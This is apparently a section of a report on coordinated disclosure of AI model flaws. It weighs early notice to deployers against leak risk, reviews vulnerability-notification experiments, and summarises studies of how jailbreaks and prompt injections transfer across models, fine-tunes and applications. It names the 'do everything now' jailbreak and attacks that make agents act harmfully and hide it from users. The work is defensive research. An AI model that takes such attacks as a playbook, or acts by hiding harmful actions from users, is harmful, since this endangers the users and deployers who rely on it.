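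Dependence can also reduce the chance of a leak. Suppose the 200 deployers share 20 outside security firms, and only the firms receive the notice. Then 25 parties in total would know about the flaw, and if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the overall chance of a leak would be about 2.5%.

The PHP case can't tell us what p is. It is one embargo, and people wrote about it because it failed.

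The formula leaves out independent discovery, which can also end a secret without a leak. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause as one of the PHP flaws on the August day that Calif reported that flaw, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Lorenc says that after a researcher mentioned that something was coming in PHP, Chainguard found the same issue in one night in October, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt.

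Attackers may have known too. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches. The PHP Foundation's board member insists that vendors had seen only probing and no confirmed exploits. Both accounts can be true, since attempts can fail. Either way, by that weekend the embargo gave less protection than its members probably thought.

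### When early notice pays

Telling deployers early is worthwhile if the harm their mitigations prevent during the embargo exceeds the added probability of a leak multiplied by the harm a leak would cause. This condition is an illustration, not an established rule, and all the money figures below are invented.

Suppose 200 companies, including the airline, run assistants on the same hosted model, and the embargo lasts from 1 to 22 March. In those three weeks, attackers who find the flaw on their own would do an expected $15,000 of harm at each company. Restricting the assistant to the logged-in passenger's booking saves $10,000 of that, after subtracting the cost of a less useful assistant. If the attack method leaks before the fix, a company that has restricted its assistant loses $10,000, and one that hasn't loses $30,000.

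Telling all 200 companies prevents $2 million of harm, but it raises the chance of a leak from 0.5% to about 19%. A leak would now cost $2 million, because every company has restricted its assistant. The added risk therefore has an expected cost of about $0.4 million, well below the harm that early notice prevents.

Now suppose that the flaw makes the assistant invent refund rules. Restricting its access to bookings would not prevent this, and switching it off would cost the airline more than the wrong answers do. No mitigation is worth using, so early notice prevents no harm. But early notice still raises the chance of a $6 million leak by 18 percentage points, an expected loss of $1.1 million. The airline is therefore better off not being told until the fix is ready.

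The total number of deployers also matters. The table's last two rows are for the original booking flaw, but with a hypothetical 2,000 companies depending on the model.

| Who hears early | Harm prevented | Added chance of a leak | Harm of a leak | Expected cost of added leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 deployers, mitigation available | $2 million | 18 points | $2 million | $0.4 million |
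| All 200 deployers, no useful mitigation | $0 | 18 points | $6 million | $1.1 million |
| 200 of 2,000 deployers, mitigation available | $2 million | 18 points | $56 million | $10.1 million |
| All 2,000 deployers, mitigation available | $20 million | 86 points | $20 million | $17.2 million |

With these numbers, telling a tenth of the deployers is worse than telling all or none of them, because the 1,800 companies that aren't told bear most of the harm of a leak and get none of the protection. Telling all 2,000 does slightly more good than harm, but a leak is then so likely that the provider should plan as if the notice were public.

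The result is sensitive to two assumptions. If attackers are ten times less likely to find the flaw by themselves, mitigations by the original 200 companies prevent only $0.2 million of harm, which is less than the cost of the added leak risk. The calculation also assumes that every company acts on the notice. If fewer than about 40% do, early notice costs more than it saves, so the experiments on how recipients respond to warnings are important here.

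### Telling one airline and not its rival

CERT/CC asks what criteria a coordinator would use to notify one service provider and not another. It adds that the pattern of who knows what can get so complicated that a leak becomes certain, at which point "you might as well go public".

If the provider tells our airline but not a competing one, the competitor's passengers stay exposed for three weeks. They may be worse off, because an attacker who finds our airline's assistant locked down can move on to the competitor's. The competitor might reasonably ask whether our airline heard first because it had the larger contract.

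Economic research supports some of this worry. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a public body that decides how long a vendor has to release a patch before disclosure. In one extension of the model, letting some users protect themselves with a workaround can increase the total loss to society, because those users make the others worse off. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, compare public advisories with a company that pays finders for flaws and shares them with its subscribers. In their model, the company almost always does worse if it is unregulated, because it has an incentive to leak the flaws.

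OpenSSL has also struggled with who should get advance notice of flaws. IT World Canada reported that its September 2014 policy ruled out paid access to advance patches and told recipients not to market their advance notice as a competitive advantage. OpenSSL's current *Security Policy* gives advance notice mainly to makers of general-purpose operating systems, but it also allows notice to organisations that have a commercial relationship with OpenSSL. Recipients can lose this access if they leak information or add no value over time.

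The fairest criterion for deciding whom to notify of a model flaw is probably what a deployer can do about it. In the booking example, the provider would notify every customer whose assistant can read or change other people's records, whatever the customer pays, and leave out those whose assistants only answer general questions. This treats the two airlines alike and excludes companies that would add to the leak risk without preventing any harm. But the provider may not know which customers belong in the group, particularly if they get the model through a cloud company.

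### Staged notice, and notice without the method

Notice doesn't have to go to everyone on the same day or with the same contents. OpenAI, which helped coordinate the PHP response, proposed a staged process on 21 October 2026 in *Patch the Planet*. It is for critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, not for flaws in AI models. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, summarises its five stages:

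1. The software's maintainers, the researchers and technical partners confirm the bug and build and test a fix.
2. Affected organisations get a head start. For instance, a hosting company might test a mitigation.
3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Once the plans for the fix and disclosure settle, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch ships, responders publish guidance and keep helping while operators install it.

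Who gets early access depends on how far an organisation protects others, how much time it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep sensitive details secure. The maintainers make the final decision and should apply the same criteria to comparable organisations. An airline that needs two weeks to test changes would have a strong claim based on preparation time, though it might not be able to keep the details secure. OpenAI is still asking for advice on how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks.

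Telling deployers late is less risky than telling them early for two reasons. A deployer that knows about the flaw for three days has less time to leak it than one that knows for three weeks, and if the flaw leaks three days before the fix, attackers have only three days to use it. The PHP leak came two days before the planned release, and the developers could limit the damage by releasing a day early. The drawback of late notice is that the airline's passengers go unprotected until the final stage.

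The contents of the notice can also vary. Under OpenAI's plan, each participant gets what its job requires, from traces of attacks in network logs to a working exploit. For the airline, the provider could write that an assistant built on its model may disclose any records it can access, and recommend that the airline limit the assistant's access to the logged-in passenger's booking, with the end of the week as the deadline. The notice would leave out the input that triggers the flaw.

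Leaving the method out of the notice makes a leak less harmful, though no less likely. In the example where the provider tells 200 of 2,000 deployers, a leak of the full method costs $56 million. If a leaked notice without the method caused a tenth of that harm, the expected cost of the added leak risk would fall from $10.1 million to $1 million, below the $2 million of harm prevented.

If the notice leaves out the method, the airline can't test whether its restriction works or search its logs for the input, and its managers may ignore a recommendation that looks like routine good practice. The notice still contains clues for attackers. OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability, and an attacker who knows roughly what to look for can easily probe a chat assistant through its chat window.

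How the parties communicate also matters. If all 205 parties in the earlier example could write to one another, there would be 20,910 pairs. CERT/CC has historically preferred a hub-and-spoke arrangement, where each party talks only to the coordinator, who can become a bottleneck. For very large cases it has sometimes used conference calls and shared mailing lists, which are more efficient, but they also let rumours spread. In the PHP case, a shared Slack channel carried the reports that Lorenc took as evidence of attacks and the Foundation's board member considered mere probing.

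### When to tell passengers

Telling end users early would also alert attackers, because a message to several million travellers cannot be kept secret. The provider can keep the flaw secret among 200 companies, at least for a while.

Users may gain little from being told about the flaw. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal observe in *Network Security* that disclosing a vulnerability with an update protects only the customers who install the update, while the disclosure itself helps attackers work out the flaw. A passenger who uses an airline's chat assistant has no update to install. They can avoid the assistant or keep their passport number out of it, but their booking is in the airline's system either way, and avoiding the assistant doesn't protect that booking if someone else can use the assistant to read it.

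The airline can protect all its passengers at once by restricting the assistant or taking it down for maintenance, and it needn't explain why. This is a strong reason to tell deployers before end users. It is also a reason to tell deployers early, because otherwise nobody can protect the passengers without alerting attackers.

A public warning before a fix is warranted when the danger comes from what users do, such as following an assistant's wrong medical advice, and a simple change of behaviour avoids it. It is also warranted when attackers already know about the flaw. After the PHP leak, the EU's emergency response team, CERT-EU, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published warnings before the patches were out. Poireault reports that CERT-EU suggested isolating internet-facing applications where immediate patching was not feasible. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked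 alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. These warnings were for people who run websites, not for people who visit them, but the same reasoning applies to warning the public, because withholding a warning once attackers have the method mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

A public warning is less clearly helpful when there has been no leak. In 2022 OpenSSL announced the release date of a fix for a critical flaw, without sharing much technical detail. Some security specialists objected that the announcement gave attackers more opportunity, as SC Magazine reported in *IT defenders race to scope out the threat*, but it at least let administrators schedule staff for the day. A similar announcement to passengers about the airline's assistant would have most of the drawbacks and little of the benefit, because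 passengers could not have made even that kind of preparation.

Once the flaw is fixed, there is little reason not to tell passengers about it. The airline should notify those whose bookings an attacker read as soon as it identifies them in its logs, even if the law doesn't require it, so that they can watch for fraud or change their travel details.

### Shorter embargoes in 2026

Finders have started to shorten embargoes because they expect flaws to stay secret for less time. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* that, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it would cut its standard disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. It will also aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply instead of 30, and will wait 30 days after a patch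 instead of 45 before sharing full technical details.

Anthropic's reasons are that AI models can now help write fixes, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by others. It will agree on a different timetable where a flaw can't be fixed quickly, as in critical infrastructure, and it keeps its existing seven-day window for flaws that attackers are already using.

Anthropic's policy, like OpenAI's staged plan, concerns ordinary software. It covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's code and sets no deadline for Anthropic to repair a flaw in Claude. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also concerns third-party software.

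Some maintainers have considered giving up embargoes. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects with a 90-day limit, describes the problem in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). The flood of reports was causing accidents that broke embargoes before deployers had enough warning, and developers were pasting embargoed details into public AI services to get help. Stanley reasoned that making each report public on arrival would let more people work on it. Colleagues replied that some AI services promise not to train on customers' data, that new data takes about six months to reach a model, and that finding the same bug with AI still costs time and money. For now, Stanley has settled for reminding colleagues to use embargoes only when necessary.

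Arora and colleagues offer some theoretical support for short deadlines. In their model, a vendor typically releases its patch later than would be best for society, and a shorter protected period pushes it to release sooner. They also find that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. It is uncertain how far this applies to a model provider. A vendor can often speed up an ordinary patch by putting more people on it, but a provider may not know how to train a weakness out of its model, however much it spends.

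A short embargo makes early notice to deployers more important if the provider can't meet the deadline. Suppose the researcher gives the provider 30 days from 1 March, but the provider needs 60 to retrain the model. The flaw becomes public on 31 March with no fix, and for the next month the airline's passengers depend entirely on the airline for protection. The airline would need the last few days of March to restrict its assistant and test the change. Telling 200 deployers three days before publication adds less than 3 percentage points to the chance of a leak, if each deployer's one-in-a-thousand risk of leaking over three weeks is spread evenly across the days.

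## Experiments on notifying affected parties in large numbers

In the example of 200 companies that rent the same model, early notice does more harm than good if fewer than about 40% of them act on it. Experiments with ordinary software give some idea of what share to expect. Security researchers scan the internet for machines with a particular flaw, email the operators of a random sample of them, and keep scanning to see who fixes it. The operators who get no email are a control group that shows how many would have fixed the flaw anyway.

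### How many operators acted

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, let attackers read a server's memory, including private encryption keys. OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April 2014, amid worldwide publicity. Three weeks later, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues looked up contacts for the operators of about 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). They emailed half of the roughly 4,600 contacts on 28 April and the rest on 7 May, so the second half served as a control group until then. After eight days, 39.5% of the first half had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8% of the second half.

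All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed. They mostly said that they did not control the affected servers or that their own scans had missed them. The airline, by contrast, would be learning of its model's flaw for the first time.

*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) tested notifications about known and unknown flaws on 44,790 websites. Most of these sites ran old versions of the publishing software WordPress, with flaws that an update would remove. The other 925 were popular sites with flaws that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had told the owners. The researchers notified four groups of sites by different routes, with two reminders over a month, and did not notify a fifth group.

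By the end, 25.8% of the notified WordPress sites were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23.3% of the control group. The control sites improved mostly because their owners had updated WordPress anyway. Among the popular sites, the figures were 12.6% and 2.2%. The popular sites are closer to the airline's case because their owners had no other way to learn of the flaws. Nine of the 93 repaired sites had used the same script from an outside supplier, and a single repair fixed all nine, much as a change to a hosted model would reach every customer.

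In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) notified operators about three other problems: industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls that were stricter on one type of network address than on another, and servers that attackers were using to flood other sites with traffic. Detailed emails sent straight to the operators worked best. Li's doctoral thesis, *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (2019), which reprints the study, reports a gain of 11 percentage points for the first two problems. For the flood servers, no kind of notice made a significant difference. Many operators had already heard warnings about that problem and had not acted, even when attackers were using their servers.

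| Flaw | Sample | Delivery | Fixed after notice | Fixed in control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | About 4,600 contacts | Failed for at least 11% of the first half | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 points |
| Old WordPress flaws | 43,865 sites | Somebody opened the report for 5.4% of notified sites | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.5 points |
| Unknown flaws in popular sites | 925 sites | Somebody opened the report for 22% of notified sites | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10.4 points |
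| Exposed industrial systems and firewalls, best method | About 6,100 contacts | More than 85% never replied | Up to 18% | Less than half as many | About 11 points |
| Flood servers | About 6,000 contacts | 93% never replied | Under 6% | Similar | Not significant |

The figures for Heartbleed and for Li's experiments count an operator as having acted if it fixed even one machine, and many fixed only some of theirs. The firewall comparison is also weaker than the rest because it had no control group. Li and colleagues had to notify everybody before a related paper came out, so they used the operators' behaviour in the 25 days before the emails as a baseline.

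If the 200 companies in the example responded like the owners of the popular sites, about 13% would restrict their assistants. Early notice would then prevent about $0.25 million of harm and add about $1 million in expected leak costs. The leak estimate assumes that every company could leak the notice, but a company that never opens it probably won't, though its passengers also get no protection. If only the 22% that open the notice could leak it, the added cost falls to about $0.23 million and early notice roughly breaks even.

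### Finding a working contact

Recipients opened only 2,064 (5.8%) of the 35,832 reports that Stock and colleagues sent. Once someone had opened a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. People who open a stranger's security report are probably more careful than average, so the rate might have been lower among the other owners if the emails had reached them. Still, delivery seems to have been the larger problem.

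One group of sites received emails at standard addresses such as "security@" and "info@" followed by the site's name. For half of the WordPress sites in this group, every email bounced. Emails to another group went to the address in WHOIS, the public register of who controls a website, but 19% of the WordPress sites in that group had none listed. Spam filters rejected messages for 562 sites and probably deleted others without a reply. Popular sites were easier to reach at the standard addresses, where recipients opened 20% of the reports, compared with 3% for the WordPress sites. An airline probably resembles the popular sites more, but 20% is still a poor response.

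Going through an intermediary was not much better. The five largest hosting companies in the experiment hosted 2,082 of the sites, and none of them opened a report. Of the 20 national response teams that Stock and colleagues contacted, 18 reacted, but ten of those never opened a report, and the researchers suspect that those ten did not forward the notices. Ops-T, a closed community of security professionals, did much better. It accounted for about a quarter of the reports opened through response teams and similar bodies, but a researcher without access to it could not have got this result.

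All of these routes produced small gains for the WordPress sites. According to USENIX's *Errata Slip*, which corrects the published figures, notifying WHOIS contacts worked best, with 13.8% more sites fixed than in the control group, and notifying the standard addresses worked worst, with 7.7% more. In absolute terms, those gains are only about 3 and 2 percentage points.

Li's comparison is less favourable to intermediaries. Two days after the firewall notices, 9.8% of operators who received detailed emails directly had fixed something. The figure was 3.1% when the researchers went through national response teams, and 1.4% when they asked US-CERT, the American government's team, to pass the information on. The US-CERT result was not statistically different from that of sending nothing. One national team told the researchers it had received nothing from US-CERT, and Li suspects that US-CERT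 did not pass the reports to anyone.

These results are a reason to ask a coordinator exactly whom it will notify and when. They are weaker evidence against using a coordinator at all, because the teams in both experiments received unsolicited lists of thousands of machines. A coordinator that accepts a case about a model flaw has agreed to work on it, and may need to contact only a few providers.

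Finding contacts is still difficult. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, a 2025 paper on reaching affected parties at scale, attributes this partly to how many parties can be involved in running one system. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) describes the same difficulty for industrial control devices, whose operators Li and colleagues tried to reach ten years earlier.

The best results in Li's thesis came from Google, which already had a way to contact some of the website owners it needed to reach. Li examined 760,935 incidents in 2014 and 2015 in which attackers had taken over a website. More than 75% of owners cleaned up their site when Google could write to them through Search Console, its service for website managers, compared with 43.4% when Google only put a warning in its search results.

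Google did not assign owners to these groups at random, and owners who sign up for Search Console may be more diligent than others. They also had a strong incentive to act, because warnings were driving visitors away. Li calls this close to a best case. Search Console also had limited reach, since only 22% to 32% of incidents, depending on the type of warning, involved an owner who had signed up.

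A model provider with an account for each customer is in a position like Google's. If 75% of the 200 companies restricted their assistants, early notice would prevent $1.5 million of harm and add only about $0.5 million in expected leak costs, even if every company could leak. This is a good reason for the provider, or the cloud company if it holds the accounts, to send the notice. An email from a researcher the airline has never heard of is more likely to go to spam.

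### What to write, and how long to wait

Evidence on the content of notices is mixed. Li found that detailed emails about firewalls were 56.5% more effective than short ones after two days, but the gap narrowed later and was not statistically significant. Detailed emails did lead to fewer requests for more information. Of the 23 contacts who wrote back with such requests, 15 had received a short message without a link and three a detailed one.

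Stock and colleagues later emailed full details to the control-group sites that were still vulnerable. The WordPress sites among them did worse than those that had received a link to a report, possibly because long emails with many links triggered spam filters or looked suspicious. When Li and colleagues translated notices into German and Dutch, the translations led to fewer fixes than the English versions. Some recipients suspected phishing because they did not expect an American university to write in their language.

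Most recipients who were going to act did so quickly. From the fifth day, operators who had received firewall notices were fixing machines no faster than the control group. Owners of the popular websites took longer because they had to develop a fix first. An airline that only needs to change a permission might do so in days, which supports telling deployers shortly before publication instead of at the start of a long embargo.

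Stock and colleagues saw more people open reports after each reminder, but Li found that a second email a month later made no difference. If the airline hasn't responded after about a week, it probably makes sense to send one reminder and then try a different person there.

### How individuals respond

In *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2023) studied what people do when they learn that a company has exposed their personal data. They asked 413 people for an email address, looked it up in the data breach database Have I Been Pwned, and showed each affected person up to three breaches that involved them. Of the participants, 73% had been in at least one breach, and they had not known about 74% of the breaches they were shown.

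For more than half of the breaches, participants had already changed their passwords or said they very likely would. About six months later, 108 of them answered a second survey, and many had not done what they intended. Some didn't care enough or thought the effort would outweigh the benefit, while others had forgotten or felt that nothing they did would help. The most common actions were checking financial statements and changing passwords.

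The survey had no control group and relied on self-reports. The quarter of participants who returned may also have been more interested in security than the rest. But those biases would probably make people look more active than they are, so the gap between intention and action is probably at least as large as it appears.

Publicity alone reaches some people. A Pew Research Center poll of 1,501 American adults after Heartbleed, described in the news report *Survey* (2014), found that 39% had changed passwords or closed accounts, while 36% of internet users had not heard of the flaw. Heartbleed had unusually heavy coverage and came with simple advice. *What breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2021) used records of people's browsing and found that only 16% visited a web page about any of six widely publicised security incidents. People may have heard about the incidents elsewhere, but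 few read about one online even when it had probably affected them.

Airline passengers have even less to gain from a warning than these people did, because they cannot protect their bookings from a flawed assistant.

### Differences between these operators and AI deployers

It will almost certainly be hard to reach the right person in AI too, and a sender whom the recipient already knows will almost certainly still have an advantage. The rates found in these experiments may not carry over, partly because the researchers could see which systems were vulnerable by sending a server a harmless test message or checking which version of WordPress a site was running. The name of the model inside an airline's assistant is often hidden, so a researcher cannot list the model's users by scanning the internet. Only the provider or the cloud company has such a list.

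Most recipients in these experiments could also apply a fix themselves. Durumeric and colleagues left out embedded devices (equipment with built-in software) because administrators probably couldn't patch many of them. These devices made up 56% of the vulnerable machines they had found. We can therefore learn little from their result about recipients who have to wait for someone else's fix, as the airline does with the model.

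The airline can restrict its assistant, but that makes the product less useful, whereas updating WordPress normally has little downside for a site. This could make deployers less willing to act than website owners. But an airline has more staff than a typical small website and more to lose if strangers read its passengers' bookings. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

A provider could also do more than send a notice. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied quarantine, or cutting off a vulnerable system until its owner fixes it. They chose this approach because notices so often fail to reach the right party or give it a reason to act. An AI provider might similarly block assistants from using outside tools until each deployer confirms that it has restricted its assistant's access. That would protect passengers of an airline that didn't read the notice,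 but it would also break products that were already safe.

The experiments provide little evidence about the risk that notified parties will leak a flaw. Heartbleed and the WordPress flaws were already public. The flaws in the 925 popular sites were not, but most were specific to one site, so an owner who talked about the notice would mainly have endangered their own visitors. By contrast, a deployer that leaks a model flaw endangers the customers of every other company using the model.

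### An equivalent experiment with AI deployers

All of these experiments involved websites, servers or other devices, and it is unclear whether anyone has run an equivalent one with AI deployers. A model provider would be best placed to do so. It could notify a random half of the affected customers first and the other half a few days later, as Durumeric and colleagues did, to compare the two groups without leaving anyone uninformed for long. If the danger were urgent, the provider should notify everyone at once and test only different wordings or channels.

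The provider would need to record how many notices arrived, how many reached someone with authority over the assistant, and how many companies restricted it and how quickly. Checking whether and when a company restricted its assistant is harder than rescanning a server. If the airline limits its assistant to the logged-in passenger's booking, the airline's own software enforces the limit, and the provider may see no change. The airline would have to confirm the restriction or let someone test it.

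With 100 companies in each half, the experiment could probably detect a difference as large as the one for the popular websites, but not one as small as the 2.5 points for WordPress. It also could not measure the risk of leaks. If each company had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, most likely none of the 200 would leak, and the same would be true if they were several times more careful.

A provider could begin with a drill in which it sends customers a test notice through the usual security channel, asks them to confirm receipt and name the person who can restrict the assistant, and counts the replies. The drill would not show whether customers would act on a real warning, but it would give the provider working contacts before it needed them.

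## Tests of which products inherit a model's flaw

A provider that has run such a drill can reach its own customers, but other providers' models may have the same flaw, and some of its customers' products may not have it. The finder has less information. The researcher in our example knows of three assistants that respond to the same input but doesn't know which model any of them uses.

### From one provider's model to another's

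Most tests of how flaws spread use jailbreak or prompt injection attacks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that jailbreaks developed on openly available models could work on other companies' chatbots. Later tests have found such transfer to be very uneven. In *One Leak Away* (2025), Tan, Wen and colleagues retried the 2023 method on fine-tuned versions of eight open models. It succeeded on 40.2% of harmful requests to versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B, but on only 0.6% of those to versions of the larger Llama 2 13B.

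The largest recent comparison between providers comes from a prompt-injection competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants tried to make 13 models take a harmful action and hide it from the user. The organisers then re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These models are now at least about a year old, so their ranking matters less than how attacks transfer between models.

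Attacks that had worked on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, were the most likely to work on other models. These 44 attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A finder should therefore expect to contact several providers after breaking one of the most resistant models, but may need to contact only one after breaking a weak model.

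Forty-four attacks is a small number, though. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to others, which would make transfer look more common than it is. And they could see the whole conversation before attacking, which a real attacker usually can't.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried 10,329 jailbreak inputs on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with ten responses to each input. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts internally. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, so low similarity doesn't mean that a model is safe. The comparison requires access to a model's internals, so an outside finder can't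 make it for a closed model.

Angell and colleagues also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks then transferred better between the two. If a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model, its model may therefore pick up some of the same weaknesses, even though the company copied no weights.

*ThinkTrap* (2025) reports a similar result for inputs that make a model produce extremely long answers, which can overload a service. The inputs came from tests on a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. They remained largely effective on Qwen models trained on the same outputs, but lost much of their effect on other Llama models. In this case, shared training data predicted which models had the flaw better than model family did.

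### From a base model to its descendants

Many companies download an open model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Tan and colleagues tested whether flaws survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight base models in five ways each, on general instructions, mathematics or code, and tried 100 harmful requests on each version. They developed jailbreaks for these requests on the base model, without access to the fine-tuned version they were attacking.

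An adapted version of an existing method succeeded on between 9% and 40% of requests, depending on the base model. The researchers' own method, designed to transfer to descendants and guided by the other four fine-tuned versions, succeeded on 63% to 89%. So a single input often stops working after fine-tuning, even though a more determined attacker can still exploit the underlying weakness. If a finder tries one input on a descendant and it fails, that is little evidence that the descendant is free of the flaw. The results may differ for companies that add their own safety training.

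In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether models share jailbreaks because they have the same base model or because their base models learned from the same data. They trained three base models separately on each of 25 datasets. From each base model, they made two safety-trained models, using the same examples in a different order. They tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, with 20 responses to each.

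| What two models share | Correlation between the prompts that break them | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separately trained base models | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten. The base model mattered much more than the data, so products from two companies that build on the same downloaded model are likely to share its flaws, and a finder should suspect both. A provider that trains a new model from scratch on its old data can't assume the new model has kept or lost the old one's weaknesses.

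These models had only a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. The copies with the same base model were also much more alike than two companies' fine-tuned versions would be, so 75% is probably too high for real products. All 150 models had the same safety examples, which may partly explain why even unrelated pairs had so much in common.

### From a model to the applications built on it

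Yi Liu and colleagues did an early test of this kind in 2023, when they tried prompt injection on 36 applications and contacted their makers. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tests whether 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six platforms, reveal their hidden instructions. For ethical reasons, it replaces the platforms' names with letters in its results. This protects the platforms from attackers, but application makers can't tell how their own platform did.

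Custom GPTs are assistants that people make by adding instructions, files and connections to ChatGPT. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) compared these assistants with the models underneath by using the same prompts on them and on eight OpenAI models without customisation. They give their sample as 14,904 custom GPTs, but they also report that the 20 that resisted every attack were 0.47% of the total, which implies that they tested only about 4,250.

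The resistant and vulnerable assistants that named their model all gave GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. This table compares bare GPT-4 with the custom GPTs.

| Test | Bare GPT-4 | Custom GPTs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Failed | 96.5% |
| Writing malicious code | Failed | 69.5% |
| "Do everything now" jailbreak | Failed | 6.0% |
| Writing phishing messages | Resisted | 91.2% |
| Social engineering | Resisted | 80.1% |
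| Reverse psychology | Resisted | 51.4% |

Someone who tested only the base model would have missed the last three problems, which affected more than half of the applications. They would also have expected the "do everything now" jailbreak to be widespread, but about 94% of the applications resisted it. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that an assistant's resistance depends more on its creator's precautions than on the base model.

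The comparison is rough, because a model's answer about its own identity is weak evidence and the eight bare models did not include GPT-4 Turbo. But it is a good reason for a provider not to tell every customer of a model that their product has the flaw. The provider could instead tell them that their product may have it, and how to check.

### Finding the layer at fault

To find out which part of a system is responsible, the finder can change one part at a time and see whether the input still works. The researcher should first repeat the input on the airline's assistant, perhaps 20 times in new conversations, to learn how often it succeeds. Two bookings of the researcher's own are enough to test whether the assistant mixes up passengers, so there is no need to look at anyone else's. There are then four further tests:

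1. **The bare model.** The researcher rents the same model directly and tries the input without the airline's instructions or data. The flaw in our example is that the model ignores instructions, so the researcher has to supply one, such as "discuss only travel".
2. **The same model through another host.** This helps separate the model from any filters or changes that one hosting platform has added.
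3. **Another application on the same model.** The researcher can build a small booking assistant with invented passengers.
4. **Another provider's model.** The researcher puts a different model in the small booking assistant and leaves everything else the same.

| Where else the input works | Likely source | Likely recipients, besides the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The airline's own instructions, software or data access | None |
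| Another application, but not the bare model | A design that both applications share | The other application's maker; a coordinator if the design is common |
| The bare model, but only through one host | A change by that host, or a filter that only the other host runs | That host and the model provider |
| The bare model through both hosts, and another application | The model | The model provider, its hosts, and deployers that can limit the harm |
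| All of these, and another provider's model | A weakness common to several models | Each affected provider, a coordinator, and deployers that can limit the harm |

The researcher should tell the airline about the flaw in every case, because its product is affected and it can restrict the assistant whatever the cause. The researcher can do this before running the four tests, which may also save work, since the airline can confirm which model the assistant uses and which cloud company supplies that model.

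Suppose the airline does so, and the input works on its assistant in 14 of 20 attempts. It works 13 times on the bare model, 12 times through a second host, and 15 times on the researcher's own booking assistant, but never on another provider's model. These results match the fourth row of the table, so the researcher should tell the provider and the cloud company. The provider can then check whether the hotel group and the parcel company are also customers, which the researcher cannot do.

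If the input also works nine times on the second provider's model, the researcher should tell both providers and ask a coordinator to check others. If the input fails on the bare model and on the researcher's own assistant, the problem is probably in the airline's design. The hotel group and the parcel company may have copied the same design, in which case the researcher would have to write to each of them or ask a coordinator to do so.

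The researcher can also limit the small booking assistant to one passenger's booking and try the input again. If the model still fails to follow its instructions but can no longer reveal another booking, the researcher can tell the airline that this restriction is likely to work.

### What can make these tests misleading

Models don't always give the same answer to the same input. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had originally worked against. If an input works with probability q on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − q)^n. An input that works one time in five will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time, but 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time. Even 20 failures in 20 attempts can't rule out a success rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence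 level. A small difference between hosts, such as twelve successes through one and eight through another, could easily be chance.

It is also difficult to identify the model when the airline won't reveal it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, describes LLMmap, a tool that can identify the model behind an application from a few exchanges, even though the application gives the model its own instructions. Chang and colleagues used a model's responses to 50 jailbreak prompts to identify which of 75 base models it came from, with 98% accuracy. But they already had records of all 75, and the airline might reasonably mistake 50 jailbreak prompts for an attack.

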